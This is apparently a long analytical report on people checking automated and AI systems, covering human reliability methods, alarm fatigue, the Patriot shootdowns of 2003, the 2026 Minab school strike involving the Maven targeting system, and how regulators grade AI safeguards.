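Learning research suggests that the kind of help matters as well as the amount. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which secondary-school students with unrestricted AI did better in mathematics practice than students without it, but worse once it was taken away. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had solved 12 fraction problems with AI then solved fewer without it than a comparison group did, and gave up on more. They had used the AI too briefly to forget how fractions work, so at least part of the effect was probably that they were trying less hard. Neither experiment involved safety-critical work or long-practised skills.

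AI does not necessarily harm people who are still learning such work. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who had trained conventionally, but the study included only six doctors.

Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that most used short-term measures of a single task. Such studies cannot show whether practice preserves skill. A hospital group could find out by randomly assigning doctors who already use AI every day either to regular unaided sessions with feedback or to their usual work. After a year, the researchers would switch off the AI without notice and compare how the two groups handled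 their first few cases, before either had time to relearn.

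## Calculating the error rate of a person checking an AI

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes needs to estimate how many they will miss. Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear plant staff since the 1960s, using a family of methods called human reliability analysis. These methods were developed for conventional equipment and people who checked one another's work, so applying them to people who check an AI's work requires some care.

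### From a task to a probability

The analyst divides a task into steps, gives each step a base probability of error, adjusts it for conditions such as stress or a confusing display, and combines the results. Suppose a pharmacist checking an AI's proposed dose has to read the patient's weight, with a base error probability of 0.01, and then compare the dose with a limit, with a base error probability of 0.003. Suppose also that a cluttered screen doubles the probability of a reading error to 0.02. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (0.98 × 0.997), or about 2.3%.

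The best-known methods differ in how finely they divide the task and where their error probabilities come from. THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction) divides the task most finely. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) gives tables of error probabilities for acts as small as reading a meter, and the analyst arranges these acts in a tree of possible successes and failures.

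HEART (Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique) is quicker because it treats the task as a whole. The analyst picks one of nine general task types and multiplies its base probability by a factor for each of 38 error-producing conditions that applies. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) works through the case of an operator restoring a system by following a procedure, which has a base probability of 0.003. Inexperience multiplies this by 1.8, the need to use a technique opposite to the usual one by 6, and a misjudged risk by 3.4. The result is 0.11, about one failure in nine attempts. This is 37 times the base probability, and it depends on the analyst's judgment of how strongly each condition applied.

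SPAR-H, another nuclear method, uses only two base error probabilities, 0.01 for diagnosing a situation and 0.001 for carrying out an action. The analyst then adjusts them for eight factors, such as available time and the quality of procedures. In Erik Hollnagel's CREAM (Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method), the analyst first judges how much control the working conditions leave a person, from careful planning down to near-random action, and assigns a higher error probability where there is less control. In 2009, Bell and Holroyd thought CREAM needed further development.

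THERP's treatment of dependence is the most useful part of these methods for estimating the error rate of a person checking an AI. Dependence is the degree to which one safeguard's failure makes another safeguard's failure more likely. SPAR-H's treatment of dependence is taken from THERP, and HEART has no equivalent.

### When the AI's error makes the checker's more likely

Let N be the fraction of the AI's errors that a person would miss if they judged the same cases alone. A checker whom the AI does not influence misses only this fraction. In THERP, the fraction rises across five levels of dependence. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) gives the formulas in full. The table applies them to a hypothetical AI that gets 5% of 10,000 cases wrong and a checker whose N is 0.2.

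| Dependence | Fraction of errors missed | With N = 0.2 | Errors that survive, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 120 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 157 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 300 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 500 |

Working alone, this checker would catch 400 of the 500 errors. Low dependence reduces that number by one-twentieth, moderate dependence by one-seventh, high dependence by half, and complete dependence to zero.

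Dependence also affects which remedy is better. If training cut N from 0.2 to 0.01, the surviving errors would fall from 100 to 5 under zero dependence, but only from 300 to about 250 under high dependence. A hospital with high dependence would do better to reduce it to moderate, perhaps by hiding the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded their own. With N still at 0.2, that would reduce the surviving errors from 300 to 157.

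Adding more checkers helps less than managers might expect. Swain and Guttmann recommend assuming high dependence between successive checkers of routine work and giving no credit for more than two. Later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work.

The value of 0.2 comes from estimates of how well people check other people's work. Swain and Guttmann estimated that a checker misses 20% of a colleague's errors without written materials, 10% with a checklist, and 1% when taking a fresh measurement. They drew on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found between 30% and 90% of defects. They also observed that a checker who trusts a colleague often misses even a plainly visible error. Their 20% therefore seems to include some dependence already, so an analyst who uses it for N would count part of that dependence twice.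 A better N would come from people who judge the AI's cases without seeing its output.

### Dependence in experiments with AI

Some of the experiments on wrong AI advice measured professionals both with and without the AI, which allows a rough estimate of dependence. The British breast-screening readers' sensitivity for cancers the AI missed fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it, a relative drop of about 45%, which is close to THERP's high level of dependence. In the brain-scan study, inexperienced readers made 63% fewer correct readings when the AI marked scans falsely, while very experienced readers made no fewer. The family doctors in simulated consultations avoided 61% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without its advice and 44% with it, a relative drop of 28% that could be due to chance.

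These groups were small, but the professionals' N was between 29% and 39% in all three studies, well above 20%. This is presumably because AI systems tend to fail on cases that people also find hard. Dependence ranged from zero to above THERP's high level, so an analyst cannot use one value for all checkers. Nor can an analyst calculate N from the mammography experiment with 27 radiologists, because it compared right advice with wrong advice.

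### Why most alerts for rare events are false

The calculations so far assume that the person checks every case. Many AI systems instead monitor a large number of cases and alert someone only when they detect a possible problem. When real problems are rare, most of these alerts can be false even if the system is accurate.

Suppose an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity monitors 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and wrongly flags 495 (5%) of the 9,900 others. Staff receive 585 alerts, and only 90 of them (about 15%) are true.

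Perfect sensitivity would barely change the share of alerts that are true, which would be 17% (100 of 595). Raising specificity to 99% would cut the false alerts to 99 and make nearly half of all alerts true. However, developers usually have to trade sensitivity against specificity, and an AI with a stricter alert threshold will miss more ill patients.

A nurse who dismissed all 585 alerts would be right 85% of the time. Alarm fatigue develops this way. After many false alarms, staff respond more slowly or stop responding, through ordinary learning from experience rather than carelessness. Users of the sepsis model would have learned much the same from its alerts, about 88% of which were false. If nurses came to ignore a third of alerts and could not tell the true ones from the false, only 60 of the 100 ill patients would get help, even though the system's stated sensitivity is 90%.

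Designers who try to spare people false alarms can create a different danger. Uber's engineers added the one-second braking delay in the Tempe car to avoid false alarms. A hospital might more safely run a second, more specific test on flagged patients before calling anyone, provided the test is quick and is not wrong in the same cases as the first.

### How far to trust the numbers

There is some evidence that human reliability analysis works for conventional tasks. Bell and Holroyd describe a study in which 30 practitioners estimated error probabilities for 30 tasks whose true values the researchers knew. Ten practitioners used THERP, ten used HEART and ten a third method. Estimates from all three methods correlated significantly with the true values, and no method clearly beat the others. But the practitioners could have been more consistent, and Bell and Holroyd warn that two people using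 HEART may reach very different answers for the same task.

The numbers used in these methods often have less support than their precision implies. Swain and Guttmann offered dependence levels of roughly 5%, 15% and 50% as interim values, partly because assuming independence gave unbelievably small results. In one of their examples, the joint probability of three successive failures is about 1 in 67 million if they are independent, and about 1 in 38,000 with low and then high dependence. Yang and Park point out that analysts have used these levels for over forty years without a documented technical basis.

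Yang and Park estimated the dependence between failures in eight pairs of actions, using data from students running a simplified nuclear simulator with no AI involved. They used students because professional operators rarely made errors on the simulator. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, but each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the estimates of 100% comes from a single trial in which the earlier action failed. All eight pairs also had at least one trial in which both actions failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often failures are unrelated. A weak student who makes many errors would produce the same pattern even if one error never led to another. Yang and Park call the results preliminary.

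Context is even harder to quantify. Swain and Guttmann describe a factory where an inspector was supposed to look up the correct tightness for a bolt and watch the assembler reach it. In practice, the inspector asked the assembler for the figure. The assembler then tightened the bolt while looking at the inspector instead of the meter, until the inspector said it was fine. An analyst who assumed the usual 90% success rate for this check would underestimate the chance of a failure tenfold. A doctor's electronic signature under an AI's report could mislead an analyst in the same way, because it doesn't show whether the doctor looked at the scan.

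Researchers who take a socio-technical view object to treating a person as a component with a failure rate. *Human reliability analysis*, a critique written for managers, argues that the methods concentrate on low-level tasks that are easy to describe step by step, and that these are not the main source of systemic errors. An analyst could have estimated how much risk Uber added by removing the second operator from each car, but that calculation would not have revealed the mileage target that reportedly encouraged the change or predicted what managers would cut next.

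The methods are still useful within the limits set by this objection. Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their figures were good enough to compare designs and procedures within a plant, and to make rough comparisons between plants. A hospital can likewise use the checking formulas to see that dependence matters more than the checker's skill, without believing that exactly 157 errors will get through. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has also moved towards explaining dependence as well as scoring it. Analysts use its 2021 model to identify how a first failure changes the context of the next action. If an AI leaves a tumour unmarked, for example, the radiologist might spend less time on that part of the image. An explanation like this can help analysts find a remedy as well as estimate the error rate.

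### Estimating error probabilities with AI

*A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce data and reliance on expert judgement among the field's lasting problems, and several groups hope that AI can ease them. The simplest attempts look for patterns in real behaviour. *The Role of AI in Detecting and Mitigating Human Errors* (Gursel, Madadi and colleagues, 2024) describes HuREX, a framework that collects data from nuclear simulators and estimates error probabilities with statistical techniques such as logistic regression.

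*A Dynamic and High-Precision Method for Scenario-Based HRA Synthetic Data Collection* (2025) proposes using large language models to generate artificial records of operators' thinking, because researchers may need up to 1,000 observations to see an error that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. This understates the problem, since 1,000 attempts still leave a 37% chance of seeing no error. Artificial records cannot fill the gap by themselves, because researchers would need the real error data they lack to check whether the model makes the same errors as people.

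*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used language models to simulate the control-room crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The simulated Three Mile Island crew had a decision delay of 134.8 minutes, against 138 minutes in the real accident. The simulation's setup makes this close match less impressive. Each model was given a role with built-in tendencies such as deference to authority, a hidden moderator corrected any model that recovered in a historically implausible way, and the whole run covered only about 150 minutes. Even so, the simulations passed only 43.5% of the plausibility checks for Three Mile Island and 52.6% for Chernobyl. A fairer test would use an accident the models had never read about, and no moderator.

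### Bounds on AI-assisted safety analysis

Safety engineers increasingly ask AI to draft lists of hazards, which gives them a checking problem of their own. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, derived formulas for the share of hazards that engineers and an AI find together. In the main example, an engineer working alone finds 85% and the AI finds 65%. When the engineer reviews the AI's draft, four effects reduce their ability to find what it missed:

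- The draft narrows the kinds of hazard they consider (a factor of 0.8).
- They spend most of their effort verifying the draft and little looking beyond it (0.3).
- They drop some of their own findings because the AI did not make them (0.7).
- Managers allow less time (0.6).

Multiplied together, these factors leave the engineer with about a tenth of their normal ability. The engineer then finds roughly 9% of the hazards the AI missed, and the pair find 68% of all hazards, fewer than the engineer finds alone. By the same formula, the AI would have to find about 84% by itself for the pair to match the engineer working alone. If the engineer works first and the AI then looks for gaps, the pair are expected to find 90% of all hazards.

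Siddique also gives a figure of 88% for people and AI working separately and then merging their lists. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 68%, because it assumes three engineers instead of one. With three reviewers, the draft-first formula gives 73%, so most of the gap remains.

It remains, though, because of the four factors, which Siddique chose as plausible values and did not measure. The factor of 0.3 has the largest effect. It assumes that an engineer who spends 30% of the time looking for new hazards finds only 30% as many, which is probably too pessimistic, since people tend to find the obvious ones first. In THERP's terms, the four factors amount to a dependence of about 90%, far above anything in the medical experiments. At THERP's high level of 50%, the engineer and the AI would find about 80% of the hazards, still fewer than the engineer alone. They would match the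 engineer alone at a dependence of about one-third, and the medical estimates fall both above and below that. To learn whether the dependence for safety engineers is above or below one-third, researchers would have to give two groups of engineers the same system to analyse, one group with an AI's draft and one without, and count the hazards each group found.

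## How separate failures combined in two military cases

Several people had a chance to stop each of these attacks, but most were relying on the same wrong information. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which used conventional automation, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. In 2026 missiles hit a school in Iran after US planners used an AI-enabled targeting system. People who worked on Patriot have written openly about the first case, while most of the detail about the second comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

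### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot finds aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them. Its software can classify each radar track by location, speed, electronic emissions and the reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

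In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the danger of Patriot's automatic mode to logic designed for another weapon. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. A contractor's engineer told him that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system built to defend against a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more crowded air, where software is more likely to misidentify what it detects. The automatic mode was also mostly all or nothing, so operators had few ways to influence an engagement while the software was running it.

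When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to direct each step. Close calls with friendly aircraft were reported anecdotally, but none were lost, and the Army came to trust the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning against this trust, but persuaded nobody. The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that by 2002 the Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default.

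### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In the first shootdown, the software classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire on such a missile in self-defence.

Commanders then wanted a way to check each target a second time. They left the system in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. While searching for the nonexistent missile, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

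The two shootdowns killed three people. Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the invasion, including these two, so nearly one in five destroyed a friendly aircraft.

The tactical director's order was a human error in that it had an effect the director did not intend. Hawley writes that the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. If the director did not know, the order was a mistake, which better training might prevent. Forgetting would make it a lapse, and a clear display of each battery's mode would then be more useful. A separate command to fire would have protected the F/A-18 in either case. An Army board instead recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, since the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

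Hawley found more broadly that the Army had an unwarranted trust in automation. He has some stake in that conclusion because it vindicates his 1992 warning, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar one in 2005. Kahn and colleagues report that the board criticised the system's operating philosophy, displays and software, and that critics of the training said it taught "rote drills" at the expense of judgement. The crews had learned their trust in automation from their instructors and guidance, so it was not only their own failing.

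Accounts differ on how much the crews had to do. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, whereas Hawley describes the launch that brought down the F/A-18 as automatic. If a person approved one of the shots, the approval added little protection, because the person had only the software's wrong classification to rely on. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

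The Defense Science Board compared the shootdowns to the Swiss cheese model, but the layers of defense in these cases were closely linked. In the F/A-18 case, the software, the batteries and the battalion all responded to the same false track. Keeping launchers on standby was meant to add a human decision, but this safeguard worked only if the person deciding remembered what mode other units were in. A more independent check would have used other information, such as a second radar or the planned routes of friendly aircraft.

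After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific approval. This prevented further losses, but approval would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley notes that luckily no more arrived. The Army later added oversight to engagement decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It did not substantially lengthen the training, and Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

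### The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea and can also fire by itself. Kahn and colleagues compare the two systems to show how an organisation's policies can encourage or discourage automation bias when the technology is similar. An Aegis crew can automate the steps of identification separately, with one setting to send IFF queries within a chosen area, another to assign identities, and another to remove false tracks from the screen. Several qualified sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. The Navy thus left more of the decision to people than the Army did.

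The Navy's policy did not prevent a much deadlier accident in 1988, when the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian vessels at the time, reported it as military and descending. Their failure to use correct information from their system was the opposite of the error made by Patriot's crews, who had relied on wrong information from theirs. Experiments on military personnel have found both kinds of error, and a policy that reduces one can increase the other.

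This comparison is weaker evidence about policy than it seems. To show that the Navy taught its sailors to be sceptical, Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes accident. The manual may reflect lessons from that accident, so it is a poor guide to what the crew had been taught. It includes a warning that IFF equipment may be faulty, but also a rule that sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come. That rule would endanger a friendly pilot with a broken transponder whether a sailor or a computer applied it.

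The two services also faced different threats. Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles in 2003 in skies it shared with coalition aircraft, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle at sea. There have been too few accidents under either policy to tell which is safer. But the Army did have alternatives, since the Navy had chosen differently with similar technology.

### Ding's explanation: how the military buys software

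In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that both normal accidents theory and the research on high-reliability organisations start looking for causes too late, when the military is already using the software. Contractors usually develop US military software in a fixed sequence, called the waterfall model, that runs from requirements through design and testing to deployment. Operators get to comment near the end, when changes are slow and expensive. Ding expects this to produce confusing displays and hazards that nobody discovers in time.

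Patriot's history offers examples of both. Hawley told an interviewer that one early control panel was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 US soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error made its tracking less precise the longer the system ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

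A better organisational culture in the Army might have prevented the deaths at Dhahran, although Ding concludes that it could not have. An Army unit with the habits of a high-reliability organisation might have reported its long running times, and an office with those habits might have sent out the patch sooner. Ding's claim that the developers and the crews knew too little about each other's work is more convincing.

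In the 2003 shootdowns, procurement can explain why the automatic mode gave crews so few opportunities to intervene, but not why the mode was on. That was a result of operating policy, since the Army had originally advised against using the mode and changed its mind after a successful war. The waterfall model was the normal way to develop military software, so it cannot by itself explain why only some systems had accidents.

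Hawley's account combines the theories that Ding separates. He blames the waterfall process, calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Charles Perrow's sense, and says Patriot units did not qualify as high-reliability organisations. Different explanations are useful to different people. A battalion commander cannot redesign the software before the next shift but can change the operating mode and the drills, while a procurement official can involve experienced crews in designing the next version.

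### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Hindustan Times reported that a fact-finding mission reporting to the UN Human Rights Council attributed the attack to the United States and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Donald Trump said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

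Commercial satellite images show that the site had changed long before the attack. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. By about 2017, walls separated the school from the military area, and images from 2018 show brightly painted structures and a football field.

Most reported details about the US side come from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials. The table draws on The Free Press Journal's summary of that investigation.

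| Reported weakness | What anonymous officials said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stale database | The main targeting database still listed the site as an IRGC facility | Why nobody updated the entry |
| Unconnected note | An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019, in a separate system | Whether the planners had any way to find the note |
| Compressed preparation | The order for a large opening assault shortened the time for checking targets | How long anyone spent on this one |
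| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | Staffing fell by about 90% overall, and from ten people to one at US Central Command | Whether a larger team would have reviewed this site |
| Overreliance on AI | Some staff expected the Maven Smart System to detect outdated intelligence | What their training and manuals had told them about it |

Reports that staff also bypassed warnings are harder to assess. The 2019 note was a kind of warning, but if the planners never saw it, they did not bypass it. Overriding an on-screen alert would be a different failure, closer to a violation than to a slip or a mistake. Better connected databases would help planners see notes like the one from 2019, but would not stop staff from overriding alerts.

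The New York Times found that targeting officials had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images that old would date from about 2019, when the walls and the football field were already there. The military's images may have been older than reported, or less detailed than the commercial ones, or someone may have looked at them and not recognised a school. Newer images would fix the problem of outdated ones, but would not necessarily prevent someone from failing to recognise a school.

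### Human error, AI or both

Early official accounts blamed the strike on human error, not AI. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. But the anonymous officials said some staff at Central Command had too much confidence in Maven.

Maven combines more than 150 data inputs to help staff with targeting and other decisions. According to The Free Press Journal, the Minab site went through Maven with its outdated label and came out among the recommended targets. The software may have worked as Palantir intended, with the error already in the data. In that case, staff who expected it to catch such errors would have been relying on a check that did not exist. In automation bias terms, they would have made a commission error by accepting the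 recommendation and an omission error by treating the lack of a warning as reassurance.

Calling this human error and not AI error therefore rules out few explanations, and it does not identify who erred. The analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them. The people who launched the missiles had a target that others had approved. The people in between were reportedly highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility, a reasonable belief for anyone who had read only the main database. Most of the failures officials described were latent conditions, created by the people who kept the two systems separate, cut the staff and set the timetable.

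The UN mission judged the matter more severely, finding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". If senior people knew that the timetable left too little time for checks and went ahead anyway, "error" is a misleading word for their part in it. Only internal records could show whether they knew.

### One wrong entry, many reviewers

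Before the US military attacks a planned target, its process normally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers and commanders. Having many reviewers adds less protection when they all rely on the same database entry and the same old photograph, because they are likely to miss the same error. At Minab, Maven may have had the same weakness, because it was using the same classification.

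A civilian-harm specialist might have been more independent, because the job is to ask who lives or studies near a target. No specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules did not require it. Restoring the lost posts might not have been enough, though. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so each member of a full team of ten would have had about 100 to examine. The team would probably have had to choose which sites to look at, and might have passed over one listed as an ordinary military facility. A rule requiring planners to check recent images of every fixed target would not depend on someone first suspecting a problem.

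Time was short for different reasons in the two cases. Patriot's crews had little time because a real ballistic missile would have reached them within minutes. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different, especially in an operation launched by choice. The school at Minab had been visible in commercial images for years, so the lack of time there came from the schedule. Commanders could have started with fewer targets or postponed those with old intelligence.

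After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that review the underlying intelligence again, look for reasons to disqualify a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. These functions address the reported gap directly, but they will find no inconsistency if they can check only the database that was wrong about Minab. If they can also read recent images and notes like the one from 2019, they could provide a useful independent check. They could also encourage the overreliance that officials described, since staff now have a better reason to expect Maven to catch old intelligence. No published test shows how many outdated entries the functions find.

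### The unpublished Pentagon report

The Pentagon had not released its report on Minab by late November 2026. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* carried a Bloomberg story that officials considered the inquiry to have been all but complete for several months, though a Pentagon official said at the time that it was still under way. On 22 November, after the midterms on 3 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic, stated that the causes of the strike were still not public. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate intelligence review.

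A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This would not force an early release if the Pentagon can keep describing the inquiry as unfinished. Until the findings are shared, other commands that use Maven cannot learn from them, and the officials' account could still change in important ways.

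### What the Airwars figures can show

A single strike cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. To help answer this question, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the military introduced an early form of Maven there. The paper was published by Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm. The early form of Maven was computer vision software that picked out objects in drone footage. Planners used a later platform for Minab.

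Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven's introduction, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, about 35 more than before. The other 19 of the 54 extra deaths came from a higher toll per strike.

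The share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians rose from about one in seven to more than one in five. A rough calculation suggests that this rise could easily be due to chance, because there were so few strikes in the first period.

The military's rules also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" and loosened a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. It let officers further down the chain of command approve strikes, and the military used contractors more. Any of these changes could have increased the number of strikes, the harm per strike or both. Because the designation came before December 2017, the "before" period includes some months under the looser rules.

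Even the number of deaths is disputed. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, although the command's internal documents listed allegations of many more.

The analysis therefore cannot show that Maven caused the rise, and Shabibi accepts this. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which he says makes it "nigh impossible" to draw significant conclusions about its role. Readers could still take the headline of Shabibi's Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), as a causal claim. The figures better support his narrower point that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate.

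They are also consistent with AI increasing harm without making any individual strike less accurate. Maven's purposes included finding more targets and speeding up decisions. If a command uses such software to strike more often, civilian deaths can rise even if the risk per strike stays the same. The risk per strike can also rise if the same number of reviewers have more targets to check.

During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, said that he and his two friends, who died, were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the fatal error was misidentifying the people inside.

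To separate the effect of AI from that of the rules, the Pentagon would have to record whether AI helped find each target, then compare civilian harm in strikes with and without that help under the same rules. It would also need to record how long people spent checking each target, since faster detection may increase civilian harm by leaving less time for checks.

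## Setting safeguards by level or by technology

The Patriot air defence system contained no AI but could fire by itself, while the Maven targeting system used AI but could only recommend. Which of them needed stricter safeguards depends on the criterion used to set the rules. Rules based on severity, meaning how bad the harm could be, put both systems in the top class. Rules based on authority, meaning how much the machine may do without a person's agreement, are stricter for Patriot. Rules based on technique, meaning how engineers made the software, are stricter for Maven. Regulators use all three criteria, often in the same rulebook.

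### How severe the harm could be

Civil aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level from A to E, based on what would happen if it failed. Level A is for failures that could destroy the aircraft, and level E is for failures with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers must meet 71 objectives at level A, 26 at level D and none at level E.

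In the EU, medical devices fall into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually belongs in class IIa. It belongs in IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm a patient's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of most class I devices assess their own products, but an outside body must assess the higher classes.

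The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has four risk levels, from minimal to unacceptable (banned). A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. A diagnostic network in medical class IIa or above is therefore normally high-risk, and a mistake about its medical class can also give it the wrong risk level under the AI Act. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes.

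The severity of a system's failures can depend on how much authority the system has. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a tool from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, that uses a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude. The tool has level D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot always decides. If the network could change the altitude itself, its failures would be more serious and its level presumably higher. The low level is therefore justified only to the extent that pilots can be relied on to notice a bad recommendation.

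### How much authority the machine has

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into levels by what the AI may do and what the person still does. These levels are the regulator's equivalent of the automation scales used in research. The table follows EASA's March 2024 concept paper, with Level 0 added from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

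| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Can choose and carry out actions to help with the person's task | Oversees everything and can override it |
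| 2B | Does the same as a partner with a shared goal | Oversees everything and can override it |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors from a distance |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part |

At Level 2 the person remains accountable for the operation. EASA accepts that Level 3 will require new thinking about who is accountable.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 also requires extra review based on how much authority a system has. The January 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected do not need this review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt if operators supervise them and they defend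 crewed bases or vehicles against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's requirements for testing, training and human judgement.

A Patriot battery protecting a base in automatic mode appears to fit the exemption for defensive weapons, although Patriot was in that mode when it shot down the F/A-18. Maven would not need the review either, because it recommends targets and people order the strikes. The speed of a missile attack is a good reason to let a weapon fire by itself, but the review takes place years before the attack, so speed is a poor reason to skip it.

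### Which technique it uses

The use of machine learning triggers EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for certifying aircraft. Regulators have a technical reason for such rules. In conventional airborne software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. At the higher assurance levels they also measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise, because unexercised code may contain unintended functions. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a neural network's neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore give 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network will respond to the next input.

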